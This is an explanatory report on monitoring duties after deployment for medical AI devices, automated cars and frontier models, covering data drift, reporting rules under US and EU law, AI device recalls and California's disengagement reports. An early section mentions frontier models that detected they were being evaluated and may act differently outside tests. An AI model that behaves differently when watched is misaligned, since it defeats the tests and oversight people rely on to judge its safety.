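# Monitoring duties after deployment: medical devices, automated driving and frontier AI models

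## Why must a system that passed its tests still be watched?

Post-deployment monitoring means gathering evidence about a product while people use it. Medical regulators usually call it postmarket surveillance. Companies in three fields now have monitoring obligations, which are legal duties to gather this evidence, report it, or both. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell regulators about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Companies that put automated cars on public roads must report crashes. The duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are more recent. All these obligations cost money and come on top of testing before release, so it is fair to ask what the tests miss.

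### What a test score covers

A pre-release test runs a system on a collection of cases and counts how often it is right. The cases are a sample from a distribution, meaning the full range of cases that occur and how often each occurs. The score estimates how the system will do on other cases from that distribution. Suppose that software for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays scores well at a teaching hospital. The score reflects that hospital's scanners, its patients and its doctors' habits in deciding whom to X-ray. If the operating context (the users, inputs, places, tasks and surrounding practices) changes, the software may perform just as well, but the old score is no longer a reason to expect it to.

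The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote in 2025 that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks behind many AI devices "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The statement appears in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, a request for public comment that sets no policy. A frontier model's tests may not have matched ordinary use even on the day it was deployed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can respond differently to identical inputs, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently outside an evaluation.

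### Three kinds of drift, and a change in the users

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can alter its performance. If x is the input (an X-ray, a question, a camera image) and y is the correct answer, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) distinguishes three cases by which probability changes and which stays the same.

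Covariate shift, or changed inputs, occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, describes a model for predicting hip fractures that relied on particular scanner models and technicians. A new scanner changes the images without changing who has a fracture. Chatbot inputs also shift, on a much larger scale. OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans and found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025). Writing tasks fell from 36% to 24% of messages while searches for information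 rose from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A safety test that weighted each type of request by its share in mid-2024 would have had the wrong weights by mid-2025.

The frequency of the condition can also change. There are then more or fewer ill people, but they look the same as before, so P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. This is usually called target shift or prior probability shift. Finlayson and colleagues cite software for reading chest X-rays that generalised poorly between hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia.

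Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given an input, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Finlayson and colleagues list cardiovascular risk models as miscalibrated by cholesterol-lowering statins, because patients with a given set of risk factors no longer face the danger that older records implied. Covid-19 caused concept drift faster. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and sepsis.

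These kinds of change are harder to separate than the notation suggests. By Bayes' theorem, if a disease becomes rarer while its signs stay the same, a patient with those signs is less likely to have it, so a change in frequency also changes P(y|x). The terms are also used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to fix the three terms in 2012, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes how new ones have multiplied since, and the FDA's request treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues illustrate concept drift with a tool that moves from New York to California, where different chronic conditions are most common, but that sounds at least as much like a change in frequency.

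Identifying the type of shift correctly matters because the remedies differ. If a disease has become rarer, recalibrating the model's probabilities may be enough. If a new scanner caused the shift, the same recalibration can make matters worse. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites this result, from Roschewitz and colleagues, along with the warning that a large shift in inputs may do no harm. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful shifts in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model they built to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the researchers detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other routine blood tests, and the model became clearly worse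 for patients with respiratory disease. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, dropped by 0.12. Few people would have predicted that the change in ordering would matter more than the upgraded test.

The people who work with a system also change, which drift in the strict sense does not cover. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography aid on which radiologists relied so heavily that their own sensitivity to disease got worse, an effect psychologists call automation bias. Something similar is happening with AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them,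 the figure passed 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, although these users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, up from 5%). Their oversight had shifted from checking every step to stepping in occasionally, rather than simply weakening. A risk estimate that assumes a person approves each action therefore becomes less accurate as users gain experience.

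### The same software, a different meaning

A change in frequency is the easiest kind of drift to work through with numbers, and it shows how far a result can move when nobody touches the software. Take a test with 90% sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom it flags, and 90% specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it correctly leaves alone. A doctor looking at a flag wants a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who really are ill. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

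Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. For 1,000 patients the formula works out as follows.

| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 180 = 50% | 18 / 116 = 15.5% |
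| Ill but missed | 10 | 2 |
| Correct results overall | 90% | 90% |

At the lower prevalence, about five flags in six are false. Yet overall accuracy stays at exactly 90%, the total number of flags falls, and the software misses fewer ill people. Someone who tracked only accuracy or missed cases would see nothing wrong. Doctors would run into the problem, and might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

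In practice, sensitivity and specificity can themselves vary with the mix of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which one in three showed such a link, with specificity falling by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point that prevalence rose. If specificity changed at that rate in the example and sensitivity stayed fixed, the 15.5% would become something between 17% and 23%, still a steep drop from 50%. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, puts the positive predictive value of AI that looks for bleeding in the brain at roughly 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients and higher in groups where bleeding is more common, such as trauma cases.

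### What a monitor counts, and when

No single patient in that example could have revealed the problem. Babic and colleagues make the same argument about devices that output probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have, the device may be working perfectly, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but the fault appears only in the group as a whole. Detecting it requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles, patients or conversations. Ten complaints after a hundred uses are a far higher rate than ten after a million. Babic and colleagues note that the FDA's database of device reports lacks exposure figures, so nobody can use it to tell which of two products is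 safer.

A reporting trigger is the event or knowledge that starts a duty to report and its deadline. For a device manufacturer in the United States, the main triggers are a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it recurred. Drift, such as a slow change in the patient population, fits these triggers poorly because it is not an event that happens on a particular day. Babic and colleagues found no way for a manufacturer to report such a change in the FDA's system.

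In passive surveillance, regulators wait for makers, users or victims to report problems. This is cheap and can pick up failures that no one thought to look for, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem, connecting it with the product and bothering to report it. Active surveillance means searching routinely collected data, such as hospital records or vehicle logs, for failures. It requires access to the data and some idea beforehand of what a failure looks like.

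Injuries and crashes are lagging indicators, which change only after harm has occurred. Leading indicators tend to change before harm occurs. Examples include a shift in inputs or a run of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The Toronto researchers watched the model's inputs and outputs because confirmed outcomes arrive too late to guide decisions, and in many settings never arrive. But a change in these signals may not indicate harm, as the harmless troponin upgrade showed. How soon either kind of indicator can establish a real worsening depends on exposure and on how rare the failure is.

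### Four duties that come apart

Monitoring involves at least four jobs: collecting evidence, analysing it, reporting what it shows, and correcting faults, whether by retraining the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. A law can require one of these without the others. For example, a company that must report the malfunctions it knows of, but doesn't have to look for them, can comply and learn little. A company can also store all its logs for years without reading any of them.

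Even where all four jobs get done, different people usually do them. In the scheme that Finlayson and colleagues propose for hospitals, front-line clinicians flag odd results, a governance committee tracks accuracy and calibration, and developers help to repair the model. A warning can get lost at any handover. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, names this risk in its title. Its interviewees commonly described models that did well on one group of patients and failed on others, so they did not lack awareness of drift.

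### What practitioners say is missing

The broadest survey of these problems for AI is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 participants), one for outside experts (26) and one for its AI consortium (157). The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

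This work produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up and runs consistently across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers adherence to laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects on human welfare. The kinds of drift described above fall mostly under functionality, and changes in reliance under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of what participants said than of what the published papers covered, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

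Participants described basic gaps in monitoring. They had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, often could not say what to measure, and had few correct answers to check a system against. They found it hard to detect drift, set a baseline, and choose the threshold at which a deviation should prompt action. Model developers and the firms that build products on their models shared information poorly. People did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and saw little incentive to report incidents. They also complained that existing incident tracking depends on what makes the news. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked who was responsible for fixing an incident after it was found, which is the fourth duty with no owner. These are all accounts from people in the field. The report does not measure how often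 monitoring fails, so it gives no basis for ranking the gaps by the harm they do.

Other industries have worked on several of these problems for decades. *Position*, a paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop on government monitoring of AI, draws on those industries' mechanisms for sharing information to suggest what data governments should collect. Of the three fields covered here, medical devices have the longest record of compulsory reporting, including a long record of its failures. In automated driving, crashes and mileage are unusually easy to count, since a crash leaves wreckage and a car can log its miles. Developers of frontier models can inspect the conversations on their own services in great detail but see very little of what people do afterwards. A weakness that recurs in all three regimes probably comes from reporting duties themselves, while one that appears in a single regime more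 likely comes from that regime's technology or statute.

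## How are medical devices monitored after sale, and does it reveal failing AI devices?

On January 18, 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, a computer-aided test of blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, which involves passing a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow, the manufacturer, traced the error to an analyst rather than to the software. Babic and colleagues found the case among the FDA's device reports, under the label "injury".

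### One missed diagnosis in the American system

Part 803 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA published in 1995, governs such reports. It applies to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres but not doctors' offices. Patients and individual clinicians may report but don't have to. A hospital's deadline starts when its medical staff learn of an event. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury (one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage), the hospital normally tells only the manufacturer. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer learns of a near miss only if someone reports it voluntarily.

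The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA, though some manufacturers miss this deadline. The 30 days begin when any employee, even a sales representative, receives information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The company must report even without proof that its device was at fault. It must also investigate, and send a supplementary report if it learns more.

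A shorter deadline of five working days applies when an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked for such reports in writing. For remedial action, the deadline runs from when a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone who handles adverse events, learns that action is necessary. Part 803 adds that this knowledge can come from any information, "including any trend analysis", but it does not oblige a manufacturer to look for trends. Separate quality-management rules require companies to record and evaluate complaints, but this can reveal a problem only if someone complains.

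Under Part 803, user error is one way a device can contribute to an injury. Babic and colleagues treat the "injury" label on the HeartFlow report as inaccurate because an analyst made the mistake, not the device. Under the rule's wording, HeartFlow was arguably right to report, and the label correctly describes what happened to the patient. But anyone who judges the software by counting injury reports will count this one too.

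The report went into MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, which anyone can search. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the database holds the last ten years of reports and is updated monthly. Each entry has a written account and coded fields, including one that labels the event a death, injury or malfunction. A company does not admit fault by filing a report, and researchers generally have to take the written account at face value.

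A recall is a separate step. The FDA defines it as a manufacturer's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the laws it administers (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). For software, the correction may be a patch or a new warning to users, so a "recalled" program can stay in use throughout. Under Part 806 of the same code, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA then classifies the recall by how dangerous the fault is. The agency can order a recall but rarely does, and no particular number of MAUDE reports triggers one. The manufacturer investigates the event, decides whether it is reportable and usually decides whether to correct the product.

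### What European law adds

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied to new devices since May 2021, requires manufacturers to do more before problems occur. Under Article 83, each manufacturer must run a surveillance system that actively gathers and analyses data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and must use the data to keep the assessment of the device's benefits and risks up to date.

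Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan, and an annex lists its contents. The plan must set indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk, and methods for investigating complaints. It must also include a plan for post-market clinical follow-up or justify having none. In clinical follow-up, the manufacturer collects new data on the certified device's use in patients to confirm that it performs as claimed and to find unknown risks. The manufacturer of a diagnostic classifier could directly measure a fall in sensitivity by comparing the software's outputs at several hospitals with the patients' eventual diagnoses. But the manufacturer designs the follow-up, and collecting only doctors' opinions of the product would reveal much less.

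How often a manufacturer must report depends on the device's risk class. Under Article 85, makers of the lowest-risk devices, class I, update a surveillance report when necessary. Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report for the higher classes, at least once a year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or above, so most diagnostic AI comes under Article 86. The report must state sales volume and estimate the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. MAUDE lacks these exposure figures. The figures go to regulators and to the notified body, the organisation that certified the device, but the Regulation does not require them to be made public.

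Article 87 covers serious incidents, meaning those that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. A European manufacturer with a case like HeartFlow's would have at most 10 days to report it if the patient's deterioration was serious and unanticipated, and 15 days otherwise. If the manufacturer was unsure whether the incident was reportable, it would still have to report it. The deadlines for manufacturers compare as follows.

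| What has happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 calendar days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could seriously harm someone | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
| Danger to public health that needs urgent action | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Significant rise in less serious incidents | No separate duty | Must report, with no set number of days |

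The last row comes from Article 88, on trend reporting, which has no counterpart in Part 803. A manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable danger. The increase is measured against the frequency that the manufacturer gave as foreseeable in the device's technical documentation. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period and writes both into its surveillance plan. This duty is the closest either system comes to requiring manufacturers to report drift, but a manufacturer that sets a high foreseeable frequency or a long observation period will seldom have to file a trend report.

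### Why one missed case does not look like a malfunction

When an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices the failure, and an engineer can open the pump and find the fault. A report with the date, the place and a description of what happened includes nearly everything that matters.

Suppose an AI tool reads scans at a hospital where 100 patients a month have the disease it looks for. Its label gives a sensitivity of 90%, so it should miss about 10 of them. Now suppose that sensitivity falls by half a percentage point each month, perhaps because technicians have changed how they take the images. After a year it is down to 84%, and the tool misses 16 patients a month. Over the year it has missed about 159 patients, 39 more than it should have, but nobody can identify the extra 39. A doctor who discovers one missed case can't tell from it that the tool has got worse, because some misses are expected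 even at 90% sensitivity.

Part 803 defines a malfunction more broadly than everyday usage does, as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label, so read literally, a tool labeled with 90% sensitivity has malfunctioned if it reaches only 84% in practice. But that shortfall can be seen only across many hundreds of scans, while the report form describes one event and its outcome for one patient. To report the shortfall, a manufacturer would have to calculate the sensitivity first and then decide that the shortfall was likely to cause serious injury.

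Babic and colleagues describe other problems that the form misses. Emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, and a lack of usefulness is not normally reportable. A tool may give very different answers for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way, which nobody can see without comparing the two. It may also express a patient's risk as log odds, which most people cannot convert to a probability, so doctors could regularly misread it even if the algorithm works perfectly.

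The European rules fit the drifting tool better. The Medical Device Regulation defines an incident to include a "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device", so lost sensitivity qualifies without anyone having to show that it is a malfunction. Article 88 also covers the number of incidents. In the example, a single hospital would see 16 or more misses in about 4% of months even if the tool's sensitivity were still 90%, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. A manufacturer that pooled data from ten such hospitals would find 160 misses where it expected 100, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The EU's sister regulation on laboratory tests (2017/746) fits better still, because its trend-reporting article expressly covers a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the test's stated performance.

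All of this assumes that the manufacturer knows about the misses, which only later diagnoses reveal. Clinical follow-up could supply those diagnoses. Complaints will supply only some of them, and perhaps hardly any if doctors have come to regard misses as normal.

### What MAUDE holds on software and AI

Before the recent growth of AI, MAUDE contained few reports on standalone medical software. In *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, Ceross and Bergmann (2021) identified products that consisted only of software by their FDA product codes, the three-letter labels for types of device. They found 215 reports on such products among 5.1 million for 2015 to 2019, and 515 such products among about 2.6 million registered devices. Standalone software therefore made up about one in 5,100 registrations but only one in 24,000 reports. That gap could mean that software harms fewer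 people, or that people notice and report its failures less often. The figures can't show which, because registration counts don't measure how much the products were used. The search also missed software without one of the chosen codes.

The fullest study of AI devices is by Babic and colleagues. They matched devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 through 2023 and listed as using AI or machine learning to MAUDE reports from the same years. The final dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports. Of those reports, 857 (91%) were labeled malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. For devices without AI, malfunctions made up 77% of reports.

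A handful of products account for most of the reports. Machines that identify bacteria, mainly one made by bioMérieux, produced 319, many of them about misidentified microorganisms. The Dario blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, produced 275. Together these make up 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports on AI devices, against about 85% for other devices, but their own breakdown gives only 82% for the top four product codes. The 82% figure is safer, because a code can cover several devices, so the top four devices cannot have a larger share than the top four codes. This concentration does not show that the products are bad, since their makers may be more conscientious about reporting. There is no way to check without figures on how much each device is used.

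Both reports of deaths concerned Dario, and the accounts suggest that the device was not the cause of either. In one, a wife reported her husband's death by phone, and it turned out to be unrelated to the device. In the other, a husband reported the death of a user who had many other illnesses. Many of Dario's malfunction reports describe mistakes by users, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The WAVE platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely, had only two reports. In both, the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill someone, and ranking products by number of reports would still place WAVE among the least worrying.

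The reports lack much of the context that might explain an error. The place of the event is blank or marked "no information" in all 943. The date is missing in 32% and the reporter's occupation in 30%, compared with 22% and 13% in MAUDE as a whole. Babic and colleagues say that 73% don't record whether the reporter was a health professional, although the counts they print come to 65%. The missing location is mostly a general fault of the database, since 90% of all device reports lack it, but it matters more for AI because a tool's accuracy can depend on the hospital and its patients. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps later. In one Dario case the user refused to help the company's staff investigate, and in another several attempts at contact got no reply.

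MAUDE reveals some failures of AI devices, such as the misidentified bacteria and the undelivered alerts, which somebody could see in a single case. Because the form has no place to report drift, a regulator cannot tell from the 943 reports whether drift is rare or common among these devices.

Babic and colleagues propose two sets of changes. In the first, manufacturers would tell the FDA every quarter if a device's conditions of use had substantially changed or if they had significantly updated its training data (the FDA approves some software changes in advance). They would also test whether the device gives similar patients similar answers, and report how it performs in different demographic groups. The FDA would propose the benchmarks in draft guidance and take comments from industry. The second, more radical set would move away from event reports. Devices would carry a label, like the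 nutrition label on food, describing the training and test populations, and manufacturers, hospitals and regulators would exchange information continuously. A hospital in California could learn from the label that the developers had tested a tool only on middle-aged men in New York, but not that the tool had begun to fail at the hospital itself.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the quarterly report would miss input changes the manufacturer doesn't know about. An unannounced new scanner, for example, would go unreported unless someone also had a duty to check the inputs. They also suggest independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would have kept Dario's two deaths out of the database, but it would delay the most urgent reports. It seems better to report early and correct later, which Part 803 already allows.

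Balendran and colleagues focus on what a single report should contain, including the software version, the hardware, the steps used to prepare the data, any other systems that influenced the output, and the sequence of events before the error. They borrow a test from drug safety, where doctors sometimes stop a drug and restart it to see whether the side-effect disappears and returns. The equivalent for AI is to reproduce the conditions of the error and see whether it recurs. This can be easier with software than with a patient, if the hospital has kept the original input and knows which version was running.

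### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are another way to find failing devices. In June 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues published *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study that followed all 903 AI devices the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They examined whether devices with weaker clinical evidence at authorisation were more likely to be recalled. For each device, they recorded whether the public documents mentioned a clinical performance study, meaning a test of the device in a clinical setting. They also searched MAUDE and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for reported problems. The European reports were field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective action.

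Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, or 4.8%. Half of the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. The simple recall rates look very bad for devices without a study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the groups may differ in other ways, so Ren and colleagues modelled the time to recall using more than 30 factors together. The model gives each factor a hazard ratio, which compares the recall rates of two groups when the other factors are equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For devices with missing information, the ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a much higher risk of recall or a slightly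 lower one. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that its ratio was above 1, which is a lenient standard. Missing information met this standard, but they do not list the confirmed absence of a study among the factors that did, which is odd if lack of evidence leads to recalls.

Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device with no warning in either database has a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it has a clinical study, 4.9% if it has none and 5.4% if the information is missing. The intervals around these figures all start near 1% and end between 13% and 19%, so they overlap almost completely. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which Ren and colleagues cite, also found more recalls among devices without reported validation. A real effect of clinical evidence is plausible, but 43 recalls are too few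 to show how large it is.

Only two of the hazard ratios that Ren and colleagues report have intervals that exclude 1. One of them shows that products combining software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of standalone software (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the combined products and 2.1% of the standalone programs. Hardware adds parts that can break, which may explain the whole difference. But the pattern is also consistent with recalls catching visible faults more readily than statistical ones.

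The other clear ratio, 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10), is for devices that appeared in a European safety notice but not in MAUDE. The study records whether a notice or report existed at any time up to August 2024, and the model does not account for whether it came before the recall, so the ratio does not prove that European notices predict American recalls. A field safety notice announces a corrective action, so some notices and recalls may concern the same repair. The same caution applies to problems with how people used the device. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such problems on record, and the hazard ratio was 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71).

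Ren and colleagues found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled, or about half. MAUDE had a matching report for just 14 of the recalled devices. The search was careful, but it may have missed reports filed under other product names. Manufacturers presumably learned of the faults in those 22 devices from their own tests or from complaints that they did not consider reportable, though the study did not look into that.

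A low recall rate is also poor evidence of safety, because a recall requires someone to have found the fault. A device that gets worse unnoticed counts as a success in these data. The devices range from implants to programs that sort X-rays, and the study did not separate them by risk class or type of algorithm.

### The FDA's questions and the replies

In September 2025 the FDA asked outsiders how they measure AI medical devices in practice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), with replies due by December 1, contains six groups of questions. These cover performance metrics, monitoring methods and infrastructure, data sources, triggers for closer evaluation, the effect of users' behaviour on performance, and practical obstacles. The agency particularly wanted methods already in use at scale in clinical settings. It also asked how respondents "define and respond to performance degradation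 in real-world settings", which suggests that it may not have had its own definition of degradation.

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, replied on the last day. The AHA (2025) pointed out that the categories of malfunction, injury and death do not cover risks specific to AI. It suggested new fields for algorithmic stability and for differences between the training data and the patients on whom hospitals use the device, much as Babic and colleagues had. Under its proposal, manufacturers would have to monitor devices in proportion to risk, from periodic retesting of some to continuous surveillance of others. The association also proposed letting companies that submit detailed monitoring plans get several uses of a product cleared under fewer applications.

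The AHA insisted that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell, because hospitals often cannot see how those tools work. It added that rural hospitals and others with few resources may not have the staff to monitor AI at all. The AHA represents hospitals, so it has an obvious interest in placing the duty on vendors. It is right that monitoring is difficult for hospitals, but vendors cannot calculate a tool's sensitivity without the later diagnoses that reveal missed cases, and hospitals hold those records. A duty on vendors alone would therefore depend on hospitals' cooperation.

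The AHA also wanted the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to certain decision-support tools. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes these tools from the definition of a medical device if clinicians independently review their recommendations. The exemption is sound only if that review is, and the review can weaken as clinicians use a tool, as it did for the radiologists described earlier who came to rely on a mammography aid.

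Manufacturers' groups, including the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), instead told the FDA to rely on existing quality-management rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules require companies to evaluate complaints and correct faults, so a second set of procedures could duplicate some work. But they do not ensure that anyone complains when a classifier's misses rise from 10 a month to 16. The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work with health data, wanted continuous monitoring, measures of patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and data sharing between institutions, according to the summary in AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025).

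### What the FDA has done since

The most visible change is a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched in March 2026 as a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It was scheduled to replace MAUDE in May. The agency had been handling about six million reports a year in seven separate databases. AEMS publishes reports in real time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note, adds that the system reaches back to 1986 and lets users chart the data, neither of which MAUDE allowed. The note also confirms that the launch did not change manufacturers' reporting duties. Searches will be faster and cover more years, but reports submitted without a location will still lack one, and no new field records a drop in accuracy. Morgan Lewis warns companies that outsiders may misinterpret the data now that products are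 easier to compare, which is a fair concern while exposure figures are missing.

In August 2026 the FDA also issued a discussion paper for comment on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its topics included postmarket monitoring (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, as RAPS's *GenAI* reported. In October the agency published its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that they include a final version of the January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetimes, and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law but does not bind companies. None of these steps requires a manufacturer to measure an AI device's accuracy after sale.

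The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, to monitor AI devices in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time. ECRI had also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to reports about AI, and had begun to receive them. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before installing a tool, who has the authority to switch it off.

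The contract is a move towards active surveillance. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of hospital data and publish the results on interactive dashboards. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, up from the hospital association's count of about 1,240 a year earlier. The project is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be available soon.

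## What did California's disengagement reports measure, and why did they end?

Medical device reports usually follow a visible problem, and they rarely show how much people were using the device. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required more from companies testing automated cars. From 2014 they had to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, which are roughly the moments in a test when a person takes over from the automated system. Disengagements might give early warning of crashes, and the mileage showed how much driving they occurred in. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked companies by the result. By 2020 the companies themselves were criticizing the measure, and in April 2026 the DMV replaced it.

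### What counted as a disengagement

Section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement more narrowly than the everyday meaning of the word. For a car with a test driver, a company had to report a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, it had to report a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. It did not have to report deactivations for other reasons, such as a driver switching the system off to go to lunch.

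Every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on California's public roads, with or without drivers, had to file a disengagement report by January 1 for the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, who or what initiated it, and the causes in plain language. The company also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. It did not have to break down those miles by type of road, so outsiders could count the disengagements on freeways but could not calculate the rate per mile.

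The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), reported more than 9 million test miles between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025. In 2019, 62 companies logged nearly 2.9 million, according to Claims Journal. The DMV gave no total for disengagements in the 2026 release and warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

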